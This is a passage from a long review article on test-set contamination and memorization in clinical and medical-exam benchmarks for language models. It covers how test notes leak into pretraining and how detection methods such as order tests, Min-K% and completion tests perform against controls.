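Boston's style and exposure to the test notes can't have helped BlueBERT here, so any benefit from MIMIC must come from general clinical language. BlueBERT scored higher than BioBERT on the original notes, but rewriting them raised BioBERT's score by ten points and BlueBERT's by only three. BlueBERT may have learned medical shorthand from MIMIC, which would no longer help once the abbreviations were spelled out. This is only a possible explanation, because the confidence intervals overlap widely.

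BlueBERT's 29-point lead in marking drugs and symptoms is much larger than the other gains from clinical pretraining described here. BioBERT's score of 0.212 is so low that its training settings may have been poorly suited to the task. BioBERT did better on linking drugs to symptoms.

Notes from Boston may even be useful for pretraining models in another language. In *The word and the way*, He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) used a language model to translate about 330,000 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries into German. The translations supplied 40% of the words used to pretrain their ChristBERT models, which outscored four existing German models on four of five tasks. The tasks used texts such as cancer guidelines and German discharge letters, none of them from MIMIC. But the other 60% of the pretraining words came from sources such as journals, dissertations and health websites, so the translated notes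 may not be the reason for the higher scores.

Lang1 is the strongest recent case for hospital-trained models. After fine-tuning, a one-billion-parameter version averaged an AUC of 0.85 on five clinical tasks. It outperformed fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size, and its developers report that it also generalises across hospital systems. This suggests that training on a large supply of notes, mixed with an even larger amount of general text, gives a model knowledge that transfers to other hospitals. Clinical-T5 was trained on far fewer notes, repeated many times, so doubts about its scores don't automatically apply to Lang1.

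### Why deleting the test notes may not be enough

Developers who control the pretraining text can delete the test notes from it, but with hospital records, much of the same information remains in the patient's other notes.

Clinicians often start a new note by copying text from an old one. Suppose a patient has three hospital stays, and the discharge summary from the second is in the test set. If all three summaries contain the same paragraph of medical history, deleting the second summary from the pretraining text still leaves two copies of that paragraph. MedNLI is especially vulnerable because its premises come from the "Past Medical History" section, which usually changes little between stays. RadQA has a similar problem because discharge summaries often quote the findings of a scan.

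Many patients have several notes. The MIMIC-IV discharge summaries that He and colleagues translated belong to 145,915 patients, with an average of 2.3 summaries each. The average is much higher when a corpus includes other types of note. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* describes NYUTron, an earlier NYU model pretrained on 7.25 million notes about 387,144 patients, or nearly 19 notes per patient. Deleting one note from that corpus would typically leave many others about the same person.

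The overlap between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV is another problem for models trained on both, such as Clinical-T5. The same discharge summary from 2010 may be in both databases, with names replaced by bracketed tags in MIMIC-III and by underscores in MIMIC-IV. A search for identical documents would not match the two copies.

Deleting every note about the test patients is therefore safer than deleting only the test notes. Patients need consistent identifiers for this, and copies can still slip through if the databases number patients differently. Developers can look for the remaining copies by comparing short runs of words. Take this 12-word sentence:

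"Patient with diabetes and chronic kidney disease admitted for shortness of breath."

A 12-word sentence contains eight runs of five consecutive words. If a doctor copies the sentence and changes "kidney" to "renal" near the middle, a search for the whole original sentence won't find the copy, but three of the eight runs will still match.

The developers then have to set a limit on how much the pretraining notes can overlap with the test notes. Because so many notes share template sentences, a strict limit would delete a large part of the corpus, along with much of the hospital's style, while a loose limit would leave in edited copies of the test notes. When a test note is mostly template text, there is no clear line between learning the hospital's style and training on the test.

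### A small test of repeat patients

The Manitoba study is one of the few to measure how repeat patients affect scores, although it did so in fine-tuning, where the model sees labels as well as text. Katz and colleagues split 1,085 notes into training and test sets by note, not by patient, so 18 of the 217 test notes (8.3%) came from patients who also had notes in the training set. If the models had learned to recognise these patients, removing the 18 notes should have lowered their scores. Instead, average F1 rose for all nine models, by 0.5 to 2 points.

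The test could hardly have detected inflated scores, so this result is only mildly reassuring. Only four of the 18 notes described harm from a drug. Even if the best model had found all four because it recognised the patients, and had raised no false alarms on the other 14, removing the 18 notes would have lowered its F1 only from about 0.73 to 0.71. That drop is small compared with the width of its 95% confidence interval, which ran from 0.62 to 0.82.

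A model that relied on remembering patients would have got two of the four notes wrong, because the same patient's training notes had the opposite label. The dataset also has only 1.09 notes per patient, typically about 100 tokens long, which gives a model much less to memorise than long discharge summaries with several copies of the same history.

Katz and colleagues recommend splitting by patient in future work with larger datasets. Of the three MIMIC benchmarks, only RadQA splits this way, so repeat patients in both pretraining and fine-tuning could raise a MedNLI or CLIP score.

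### An experiment that would separate the effects

Researchers could measure the three effects by pretraining four copies of one general model on different texts. Each copy should process the same number of tokens, with the same number of passes over its text. The three sets of clinical notes should also contain the same mix of document types and specialties. Otherwise, as in the eye clinic, a difference between specialties could look like a difference between hospitals.

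After fine-tuning on the same labels, the four copies might score as follows. The scores are invented.

| Text used for further pretraining | Benchmark score | Gain over the row above | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 82.0 | – | – |
| Notes from other hospitals | 84.0 | 2.0 | General clinical language |
| Notes from the benchmark's hospital, without the test patients | 85.5 | 1.5 | The hospital's style |
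| The same, with some notes replaced by the test patients' notes | 86.0 | 0.5 | Exposure to the test notes |

A study that compared only the first and last rows would report a four-point gain from clinical pretraining, but another hospital in this example could expect a gain of only about two points. Comparing T5 with Clinical-T5 is essentially the same as comparing those two rows.

The researchers should also test all four copies on notes from a hospital that supplied none of the pretraining text, labelled under the same rules. If the 1.5 points come from the original hospital's style, the third copy should lose that advantage on the new notes. If it keeps the advantage, the notes it was pretrained on were probably better training data, for instance because they were more detailed.

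The effect of exposure is probably the smallest and hardest to measure. On a test of 1,400 items, a score of 86% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. Comparing the models item by item narrows this margin, but a half-point difference could still easily be due to chance. RadQA would be a poor choice because it has only ten test patients.

A crossover design would help. The researchers divide the test patients at random into groups A and B, then pretrain one model with A's notes included and another with B's. Suppose these are the results:

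| | Score on group A | Score on group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model pretrained with A's notes | 88 | 85 |
| Model pretrained with B's notes | 86 | 87 |

Exposure raises the score by 88 − 86 = 2 points on group A and 87 − 85 = 2 points on group B. Each comparison uses the same test items, so it doesn't matter if one group is harder. Averaging the two differences also cancels any general advantage one model has over the other.

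Repeating the crossover with one, five and 20 passes through the notes would show whether exposure has a larger effect when a model sees the same text many times, as Clinical-T5 did. If the advantage on the exposed group grows with the number of passes, memorization is the likely cause.

This would require several pretraining runs, but they needn't be large. In the eye clinic study, a sample of 16,384 pieces of text gave roughly the same benefit as the full set of about 1.8 million. It would be harder to find a second hospital willing to share notes and have them labelled under the same rules.

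## How can overlap with undisclosed training data be detected?

The crossover design works only for researchers who control the pretraining. Most developers of commercial models keep their training text secret, so outside researchers cannot search it for the test items.

Some developers search their training text for benchmarks and remove those they find. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) warn in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that this filtering can fail because of bugs, may cover only selected benchmarks and requires outsiders to trust the developer. Most alternatives to a direct search involve showing the test text to the model, which PhysioNet's rules restrict for MIMIC clinical notes when the model is online.

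The alternatives infer exposure from a model's behaviour. Some need log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to each token of a text. These are available for open models, but major providers increasingly withhold them, as Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues report in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026). Others need only the model's answers.

### Searching an open corpus

A few developers publish their training text, including those of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. Researchers can get the most direct evidence of overlap by searching this text for short runs of words from each test item, just as developers can look for copied test notes.

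Template sentences cause false matches, and a paraphrase or translation of a test item may match nothing. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* that, for similar reasons, there is often no sharp line between text a model was trained on and text it wasn't.

### Asking the model to finish a text

Testers can give a model the first part of a test item and compare its continuation with the original. If the model reproduces a long stretch word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data, unless the stretch is boilerplate.

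Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested for memorization in medical models whose training text they knew. They gave each model 50 tokens of that text and checked whether its continuation reproduced 30 consecutive tokens of the original. For comparison, they ran the same test on Llama 2, the general model that developers had adapted to make the medical ones.

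| Training text | Medical model | Rate of 30-token matches | Llama 2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III notes | Me-LLaMA 13B | 15.32% | 0.10% |
| Clinical guidelines | Meditron 7B | 10.48% | 1.23% |
| Journal abstracts | Meditron 7B | 0.50% | 0.51% |
| Full journal articles | Meditron 7B | 0.25% | 0.18% |

The MIMIC-III result is strong evidence of memorization. Me-LLaMA is larger than the version of Llama 2 in the table, but size can't plausibly explain a 150-fold difference. The last two rows show how much the test can miss. Meditron's developers trained it on both the abstracts and the articles, yet it reproduced almost none of either. Llama 2 may also have been trained on the abstracts, which would explain why the two models tied but not why both rates are so low.

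A long match can also be uninformative. When Li and colleagues read 400 of Meditron's 50-token matches from the guidelines, they found the same website disclaimer 192 times.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to more recent models in *EarlyDx*, a diagnosis benchmark built from MIMIC-IV. They cut radiology reports halfway through the findings, had the models continue them, and compared each continuation with the real second half and with a randomly chosen report. The longest run of tokens shared with the real text averaged 3.2 for GPT-5.5 and 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 1.3 and 1.7 for the random report. Exact ten-token matches with the real text occurred at rates of 6.3% and 3.2%, and there were none with the random report. Nemotron-550B, an open model, produced no ten-token matches.

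Li and colleagues conclude that these results neither establish memorization nor rule out exposure, partly because the samples for the two commercial models were small. The control is also limited because a random report shares the hospital's templates but describes a different patient. If the first half of a report describes a fractured hip, any model with knowledge of radiology is more likely to match the real second half than a report on someone else's lungs. Testing the model on reports it can't have seen, such as new ones from the same hospital, would show how many matches come from medical knowledge alone.

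Low overlap is just as hard to interpret without a control. In *MedFact*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the first halves of 2,116 Chinese medical texts, mostly from a company's unpublished encyclopedia, and had them write the rest. The continuations shared few words with the originals, with ROUGE-1 (an F1 score for word overlap) below 0.155 for every model. The researchers took this as support for their claim that the models had largely not seen the texts.

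The private source is good evidence for that claim, but the completion test adds little. He and colleagues did not report a comparison with text the models were known to have memorized. They also used language models to paraphrase the texts while building the benchmark. A model that had memorized an original would tend to continue in the original wording and so score low against the paraphrase.

### Testing the released order

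A benchmark file lists its examples in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find it likelier than any other. A model trained on the file may have learned which example follows which. The order test by Oren and colleagues joins the examples into one long text in the released order, records the text's log-probability under the model, and repeats this with the examples shuffled. Then

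p = (number of shuffled orders at least as likely as the released one + 1) ÷ (number of shuffled orders + 1)

If 99 shuffled orders are all less likely under the model than the released one, p is 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01. A model that had never seen the file would give a result this extreme 1% of the time.

Very small p-values require a very large number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues developed a faster version. They split the file into groups of neighbouring examples and shuffle within each group. For each group, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the released order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across groups is above zero.

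To see how sensitive the test is, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text containing ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 examples. The p-values were close to zero for sets planted at least ten times, and the test sometimes detected a set planted only twice.

The order test needs log-probabilities, and it can give a false alarm if the released order isn't arbitrary. For example, if a file groups all the questions about one image together, a model may assign that order a higher probability only because neighbouring questions resemble each other. Benchmark makers can prevent this by shuffling the examples before release.

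The test can also miss exposure, for instance if developers shuffled the examples before training. It would not detect pretraining on a benchmark's source notes, such as the MIMIC notes used to build MedNLI, because those notes don't contain the order of MedNLI's sentence pairs.

### Scoring the least likely words

A text from the training data should contain few words to which the model assigns a very low probability. Min-K%, introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), averages the log-probabilities of the least likely 20% of tokens. It had an average AUC of 0.72 at telling training text from other text.

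Min-K%++ also takes into account how predictable the text is at each point. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the formula for each token as

score = (log p − μ) ÷ σ

where log p is the log-probability of the token that actually comes next. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by how likely the model considers each one. The tester averages the lowest 20% of these scores, and a high average suggests exposure.

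If a model assigns a probability of 80% to "heparin" and 20% to "warfarin", μ is −0.50 and σ is 0.55, so "heparin" scores 0.5 and "warfarin" scores −2. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, "warfarin" scores about −10. A word can therefore score extremely low when the model assigns a different word a probability near 100%.

These methods often mistake predictable text for training text. Ke and colleagues explain that a model can predict unseen text well because it has learned similar phrases elsewhere, and clinical notes are full of such phrases. In tests by Lau and colleagues on eleven open models, Min-K% separated datasets the models had seen from those they hadn't with an AUC of only 0.60.

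Results also depend on the test material. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes two standard test sets. WikiMIA uses the dates of Wikipedia pages to label them as seen or unseen, so a detector may score well by recognising newer subjects. MIMIR is harder because its designers made the seen and unseen texts as similar as possible.

### Comparing repeated answers

If a model has memorized an answer, it may give nearly the same one every time. Zhou and colleagues used this idea to check their MedThink-Bench questions:

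1. The model answers the question once by always choosing the likeliest next token, then 50 more times with some randomness (a temperature of 0.8).
2. The researchers count the token edits needed to turn each of the 50 answers into the first one. An answer counts as a match if the number of edits is at most 5% of the length.
3. The share of matching answers is called peakedness. A question counts as contaminated if its peakedness is above 0.01.

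One match in 50 gives a peakedness of 0.02, which is enough to flag a question. If each random answer to an unseen question had a 1% chance of matching, the method would flag about 40% of unseen questions (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

The method flagged 25.2% of questions for MedGemma-27B, 11.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.4% for GPT-4o and none for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B. The researchers couldn't test OpenAI's o3 because it doesn't let users set the temperature. Some of the differences may reflect writing style, because a model that gives short, formulaic answers will repeat itself more than one that writes out long reasoning.

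On 200 questions without signs of contamination, accuracy fell notably for MedGemma and Llama, while reasoning scores hardly changed. Either memorized answers or question difficulty could explain the drop in accuracy. Models probably repeat themselves more on easy questions, which would leave harder ones in the unflagged set.

### Adding related text to the prompt

Lau and colleagues developed a method that needs neither log-probabilities nor long continuations. They ask a model for the next token at 16 points in a document, once with only the preceding text and once with excerpts from three similar documents added before it. The excerpts usually help the model predict unseen text but tend to disrupt its recall of memorized text. The score is the share of changed predictions that go from right to wrong.

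For example, in a patent text from the model's training data, the excerpts corrected two predictions and spoiled eleven, for a score of 11 ÷ 13 = 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, they corrected ten and spoiled one, for a score of 1 ÷ 11 = 0.09.

Across the eleven open models, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95. A version of the completion test reached 0.73 on average, but only about 0.53 on the two OLMo models. All the unseen datasets were newer than the training data, so differences in date may have helped the detectors.

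The new method worked much less well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and gave the right token at only about 1% of positions. The results for two DeepSeek models and Kimi-k2.6 did not clearly separate older datasets from ones published in 2026. Very capable models already predict familiar kinds of text well, so adding the excerpts can change few predictions.

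### An audit with a model presumed clean

In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tested several detectors and checked them against a control. Their audit used questions about medical images, not clinical notes, but it shows how detectors can go wrong.

The main audit covered four open models that accept images and text: InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and CheXagent-8b, a chest X-ray model. The benchmarks were the English test set of SLAKE (1,061 questions), PathVQA (6,719) and VQA-RAD (451). The researchers also ran the text detectors on 4,999 questions from a public copy of OmniMedVQA, adding a fifth model for this test, the medically trained MedGemma-4B.

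The control was BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical image questions. If a detector also flagged BLIP-2, the detector's signal probably came from something other than exposure to the benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were already public when BLIP-2 appeared, so the evidence that it was unexposed is its documentation. InstructBLIP, another general model, was also a control for the order test.

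The first detector searched 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles, for near-copies of benchmark images. Two image models converted every picture into a list of numbers, and the researchers measured the distance from each benchmark image to the closest figure. They set the distance threshold so that only 1% of a sample of the archive's figures had a neighbour within it.

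The first image model flagged 19.8% of SLAKE's images, and the stricter one flagged 4.2%. For VQA-RAD, the figures were 4.9% and 0.9%. Neither model flagged any of 2,000 paintings or 2,000 everyday photographs.

Xu and colleagues then looked at all 20 SLAKE images that either image model had flagged. In 19 cases, the matching figure showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of a different patient. The remaining case was a possible duplicate. No radiologist checked these judgments. The overlap didn't seem to help the models, which assigned correct answers about the same likelihood for flagged images as for the others, with small differences in both directions.

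The second detector was a form of the order test, with 10,000 shuffles. These are the p-values that the audit gives:

| Model | SLAKE | PathVQA | VQA-RAD | OmniMedVQA mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.139 | 0.0001 or less |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0005 | 0.990 | 0.585 | 0.0001 or less |
| CheXagent | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.0001 or less |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.443 | 0.0020 | 0.120 | 0.0008 |
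| MedGemma | – | – | – | 0.0028 |
| BLIP-2 (control) | 0.31 | 0.0016 | Not significant | 1.000 |
| InstructBLIP (control) | 0.97 | 1.000 | 0.91 | – |

LLaVA-OneVision's result on PathVQA probably doesn't indicate contamination, because BLIP-2 produced the same signal. Xu and colleagues attribute both results to the order of the questions, which PathVQA's makers apparently released grouped by source slide. Neither control reproduced Qwen2.5-VL's result on SLAKE, which remained significant after a correction for the audit's 27 tests. On the OmniMedVQA mirror, all five medical and general models gave low p-values and BLIP-2 didn't, so the researchers advise treating the mirror as contaminated. Developers may have trained on it legitimately, though, because it contains only a training split.

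Those p-values make the evidence from OmniMedVQA look more conclusive than it is. In the original test, the model reads the examples in sequence again for every new order. The audit saves one score per question, and the researchers can shuffle these scores without running the model again. A low p-value could therefore arise just because the file groups similar questions together and the model is better at some groups than others.

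BLIP-2's result supports the same conclusion. If question order had no effect on a model, its p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so BLIP-2's 1.000 is as unusual as 0.000. When the researchers sorted the questions by a code that scrambled the released order, BLIP-2's p-value was an ordinary 0.31. The other five models' low p-values also disappeared, but this would happen whether memorization or grouping had caused them.

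The third and fourth detectors both used Min-K%++, and both failed. The third compared a model's score on each question with the median of the other models' scores. It flagged any model that scored more than 100 above that median on over 5% of the questions. On SLAKE, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision each did so on about 24% of the questions. When the researchers added BLIP-2 to the group, it exceeded the median by that much on 19.8% of the questions, and the two suspected models did so on 19.2% and 19.6%.

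The cause was the choice of comparison models. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 had very low scores throughout SLAKE. Suppose none of four models has seen a question, and two score −400 on it while two score 0. Each model at 0 then leads the median of the other three scores (0, −400 and −400) by 400. If a fifth model that hasn't seen the question also scores 0, the median of the other four is −200, and all three models at 0 lead by 200. The largest leads in the audit also halved when BLIP-2 was added, from about 3,400 to about 1,700.

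The fourth detector listed each model's 25 highest-scoring questions, assuming that two models with the same list had probably trained on the same material. CheXagent, LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2 had identical lists for SLAKE, where chance would produce an overlap of less than one question between two lists. Most of the questions had short answers that are easy for many models, such as yes, no or the name of an organ.

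### Applying the methods to clinical notes

An audit of clinical notes needs the same kind of control. The comparison of Me-LLaMA with Llama 2 comes close, because Me-LLaMA had trained on MIMIC-III and Llama 2 presumably hadn't. Outsiders can't get a version of GPT-5.5 trained without a particular set of notes, but they can compare how the model handles the benchmark with how it handles similar notes that it can't have seen. Those notes should come from the same hospital and use the same templates. Newer notes may still differ in other ways, such as the drugs they mention.

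Someone also has to read the matches, because two normal chest X-ray reports can be almost identical even when they describe different patients, as was the case with the SLAKE images. Rare details, such as an unusual combination of measurements and past operations, are better evidence of a copy than a long run of standard phrases.

Even a detector with a known error rate may reveal little. When Lau and colleagues set Min-K% to flag 5% of the datasets that models had not trained on, it detected only 13.4% of those they had. At those rates, if a model had trained on 20 of 100 benchmarks, the detector would flag about three of the 20 and four of the other 80, so most of its flags would be wrong. About 17 of the 93 unflagged benchmarks would also have been in the training data, so a negative result would lower the probability of exposure only from 20% to about 18.5%.

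Weak signals also appear in models known to have trained on patient records. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) used prediction errors to try to identify which records were in the training data of Llemr, a clinical question-answering model, and also tested paraphrased text. The preliminary results showed limited but measurable leakage.

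Makers of new benchmarks can prepare for detection. Xu and colleagues describe DyePack, a 2025 method that adds marked samples to a test set before release and flags models that respond to them. It can't help with MedNLI, RadQA or CLIP, which have already been released.

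## How much of a medical exam score is memory?

Memorization is a bigger worry with exam questions than with clinical notes, because websites often publish the answers beside the questions. A question bank page may contain the case, the options, the correct option and an explanation, so a model pretrained on that page is in effect training on the test. This exposure to the answers is called label contamination. A model pretrained on MIMIC notes has mostly seen only the inputs.

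### How answers reach the training data

The questions in MedQA and MedMCQA were already public, and copies of both datasets have spread across the web. The answers to MedMCQA's official test set are private. Researchers who want to score models themselves can use its validation set instead, but those answers are public.

In *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) think that past exam and practice questions are probably in models' training data. They couldn't check, because none of the models they reviewed had a complete public training dataset.

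A model gains less from memorizing exam questions if its training data doesn't include the answers. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) estimates models' exposure to the questions of Polish medical exams and reports that the answers are much harder to find online.

PubMedQA's answers can be in a model's pretraining data even if the benchmark itself is not. The benchmark hides each abstract's conclusion, but the published abstract includes it, so a model pretrained on journal abstracts may have been trained on it. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) dealt with this by dropping every article that shared 13 consecutive words with a test item.

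Benchmarks can also contaminate one another. *MedPsy* (2026), which describes a family of small medical models trained only on public datasets, reports that some of MedQA's training questions were also in the test set of a newer benchmark, MedXpertQA. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent such overlap in *MedXpertQA* by having language models reword public exam questions and add new wrong options. Removing the test questions that overlapped with MedPsy's training data barely changed its scores.

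A high exam score can come from memorized items, from cues in the answer choices, or from medical knowledge that applies equally well to new questions. Most methods for telling these sources apart change the questions and compare the scores.

### The same questions without the choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models from six providers in September 2026. They used the 3,076 questions in which they also looked for faulty answer keys, and three settings:

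1. The model sees the question and its choices, as in the exam.
2. The model sees only the question and writes its own answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, decides whether this matches the official answer.
3. The model sees only the choices and tries to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5 decides whether the result tests the same thing as the original.

The second and third settings leave out PubMedQA, whose choices are always yes, no or maybe. The averages below cover the twelve main models, a smaller and a larger one from each provider.

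With the answer choices shown, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for the best MedQA score at 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts. On MedMCQA, the best model scored 83.8%, below the experts' 90%. The best PubMedQA score was 81.6%, barely above GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023.

Removing the choices lowered every model's score by between 24 and 40 points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average with choices | Average without choices | Drop in points |
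|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 |
| MedBullets | 303 | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 |
| All three | 2,576 | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

Lucky guesses explain only part of this drop. If the models could answer 50.9% of the questions unaided and guessed the rest from four options, they would score 50.9 + 49.1 ÷ 4 = 63.2%. If they could always rule out two options first, they would score 75.5%. They scored 82.3% on average, so the options must often have helped a model select a correct answer that it hadn't produced unaided.

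Recognising an answer takes some medical knowledge, so the 31-point drop isn't all due to test-taking tricks. Some of it comes from the scoring. One MedMCQA question asks which of the following is a gene-editing tool, and the official answer is CRISPR. Without the choices, a model could correctly name another tool, such as TALENs, and still be marked wrong. Questions like this may be one reason scores fell furthest on MedMCQA.

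The drop in score when answer choices are removed is weak evidence of memorization. A model that had memorized the wording of an answer could still give it without the choices, and only a model that had memorized the letter of the correct option would need them.

Multiple-choice scores also understate the differences between models. The larger model from each provider led the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with the choices and 13.4 without. The two medically trained MedGemma models lost the most when the choices were removed, dropping 37.6 and 40.0 points. A hospital that relied on multiple-choice scores could therefore choose a poor model for writing answers.

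### Rebuilding a question from its choices

The third setting is meant to detect memory by showing a model only a question's four choices and asking it to write the question. A model that succeeds may have been trained on that question. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%.

Models also answered questions they could reconstruct more accurately. With the answer choices shown, average accuracy was 88.4% on these questions and 81.0% on the others, a gap of 7.4 points. Without the choices, the averages were 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points.

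If memory caused the whole gap, it would raise the total score by the gap multiplied by the share of reconstructed questions. For a quarter of the questions and a gap of 7.4 points, that is about 1.9 points. This estimate combines the strongest models' reconstruction rate with the average gap for all twelve models, but the strongest models had smaller gaps. The table uses each model's own figures.

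| Model | Questions reconstructed | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest | Effect on total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 1.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 1.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 1.2 points |
| Average of twelve | 18.0% | 88.4% | 81.0% | 1.3 points |

Without the answer choices, the same calculation gives an average of about 2.6 points. Either way, the effect is small compared with the 31 points that models lose when the choices are removed.

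Even these small effects may have nothing to do with memory. A model shown allopurinol, colchicine, indomethacin and probenecid as answer choices can guess that the question is about gout without having seen it before. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another language model read 120 of the accepted reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it classified 107 as inferable from the choices and textbook knowledge, and none as reproducing a distinctive detail of the original. This check is weaker than it sounds, because the models that wrote the reconstructions had been told not to invent patient details.

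Easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct, so models could score higher on the questions they reconstruct even without memorization. To allow for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question. Models that had reconstructed a question were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly than models that hadn't (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no difference). But this comparison can't detect exposure that all the models share, and questions copied across the web may well be in every developer's training data.

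They also ran a completion test on 180 questions, once naming the benchmark and once not. Naming it barely changed how closely the completions matched the originals. Nearly word-for-word completions were rare, at 10 of 2,160 with the name and 4 of 2,160 without.

Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an earlier test in which Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, with one wrong option hidden. GPT-4 reproduced the hidden option word for word 57% of the time. There are usually many plausible wrong options, so this result is harder to explain by inference and suggests that GPT-4 had been trained on many of the questions.

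Memory could also add more than 1.9 points. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and would otherwise have missed 40 of them, so memory adds four points to its score. If the model recalls an answer only after reading the case, it may fail to reconstruct any of the 100 questions from their answer choices, and the reconstruction test would detect none of the four points.

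### Questions newer than the models

New exam questions avoid most of these problems, because a model can't have memorized questions published after its training ended. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) used four January 2026 exams for entry to specialist training in Spain, covering medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Excluding questions without a valid official answer left 839.

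The evaluation covered GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, for a total of twelve configurations. The best, GPT-5.2 at high effort, answered 94.8% of the questions correctly, including 202 of the 203 in medicine. Human candidates averaged 62.5% on the questions they answered.

OpenAI and Anthropic released these models between September and December 2025, so the January papers can't have been in their original training data. A model can therefore score about 95% on a medical exam without having seen the questions.

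Exams reuse old material, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues didn't check for overlap with earlier exams. But reuse would have to be extensive to change the conclusion. If a fifth of the questions had been copies and GPT-5.2 had got all of those right from memory, it would still have answered 93.5% of the rest correctly. If half had been copies, the figure would have been 89.6%.

The models also did well on the 147 questions where the candidates' most popular answer was wrong. On these, 79.5% of the models' answers were correct, compared with 24.4% of the candidates', so the models evidently weren't just repeating common misconceptions.

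MedQA scores may still partly reflect memorization despite the Spanish result, because the two exams may differ in difficulty and the studies used different models. A direct test would compare one model's scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty. Comparing MedQA with MedBullets, whose questions appeared online from April 2022 onwards, comes close to this. Every model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA. The models may have seen fewer of the MedBullets questions in training, or those questions may be harder. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed similar shares of both sets, 29.4% of MedBullets questions and 30.3% of MedQA questions, which points towards difficulty.

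Combining old and new questions into one score makes it harder to tell how much of that score is memory. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national exams of 2019 and 2025. The 2019 questions had been in circulation for years before developers trained these models, so separate scores for the two years would be more informative.

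Researchers can also write new questions, but small sets give imprecise estimates. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that a medical model scored 73.0% on 100 questions newly written by physicians and averaged 75.1% on the benchmarks, and concludes that this rules out inflation from memorization. But with 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 81%, so the benchmark average could still be inflated by ten points. The new questions may also have been easier or harder than the old ones.

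Rewritten questions have a similar problem if their makers also select for difficulty. Zuo and colleagues had language models attempt each candidate question for MedXpertQA and removed those that a model reliably got right. They also raised the number of options per text-only question to ten. Models would therefore score lower on MedXpertQA than on MedQA even if they had never memorized a question.

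### Changing the options

The Spanish questions rule out memory of exact items, but not cues in the answer choices. Question writers tend to make the correct option longer because they add qualifications to keep it strictly true. Always picking the longest option would have scored 34.6% on the Spanish exams, versus 25% for random guessing.

The models didn't seem to depend on this cue. García-Hidalgo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on surface features such as option length and position, and it did about as well as the longest-option rule. The models scored 93.2% on questions the classifier got right and 91.7% on the rest. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how hard candidates had found each question.

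Subtler cues may matter more. The nursing and pharmacy exam papers included questions about images, and the models answered 71.2% of these correctly without seeing the images. In some cases the text may have contained all the necessary information, and in others the models may have worked out from the choices what the image was likely to show. Gu (2025) reports the same weakness in stress tests of leading models, which could often guess the right answer with key inputs missing. Small changes to the prompt could also confuse them.

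In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. Six models, all from early 2025 or before, answered both versions of those 68 questions.

| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop in points |
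|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
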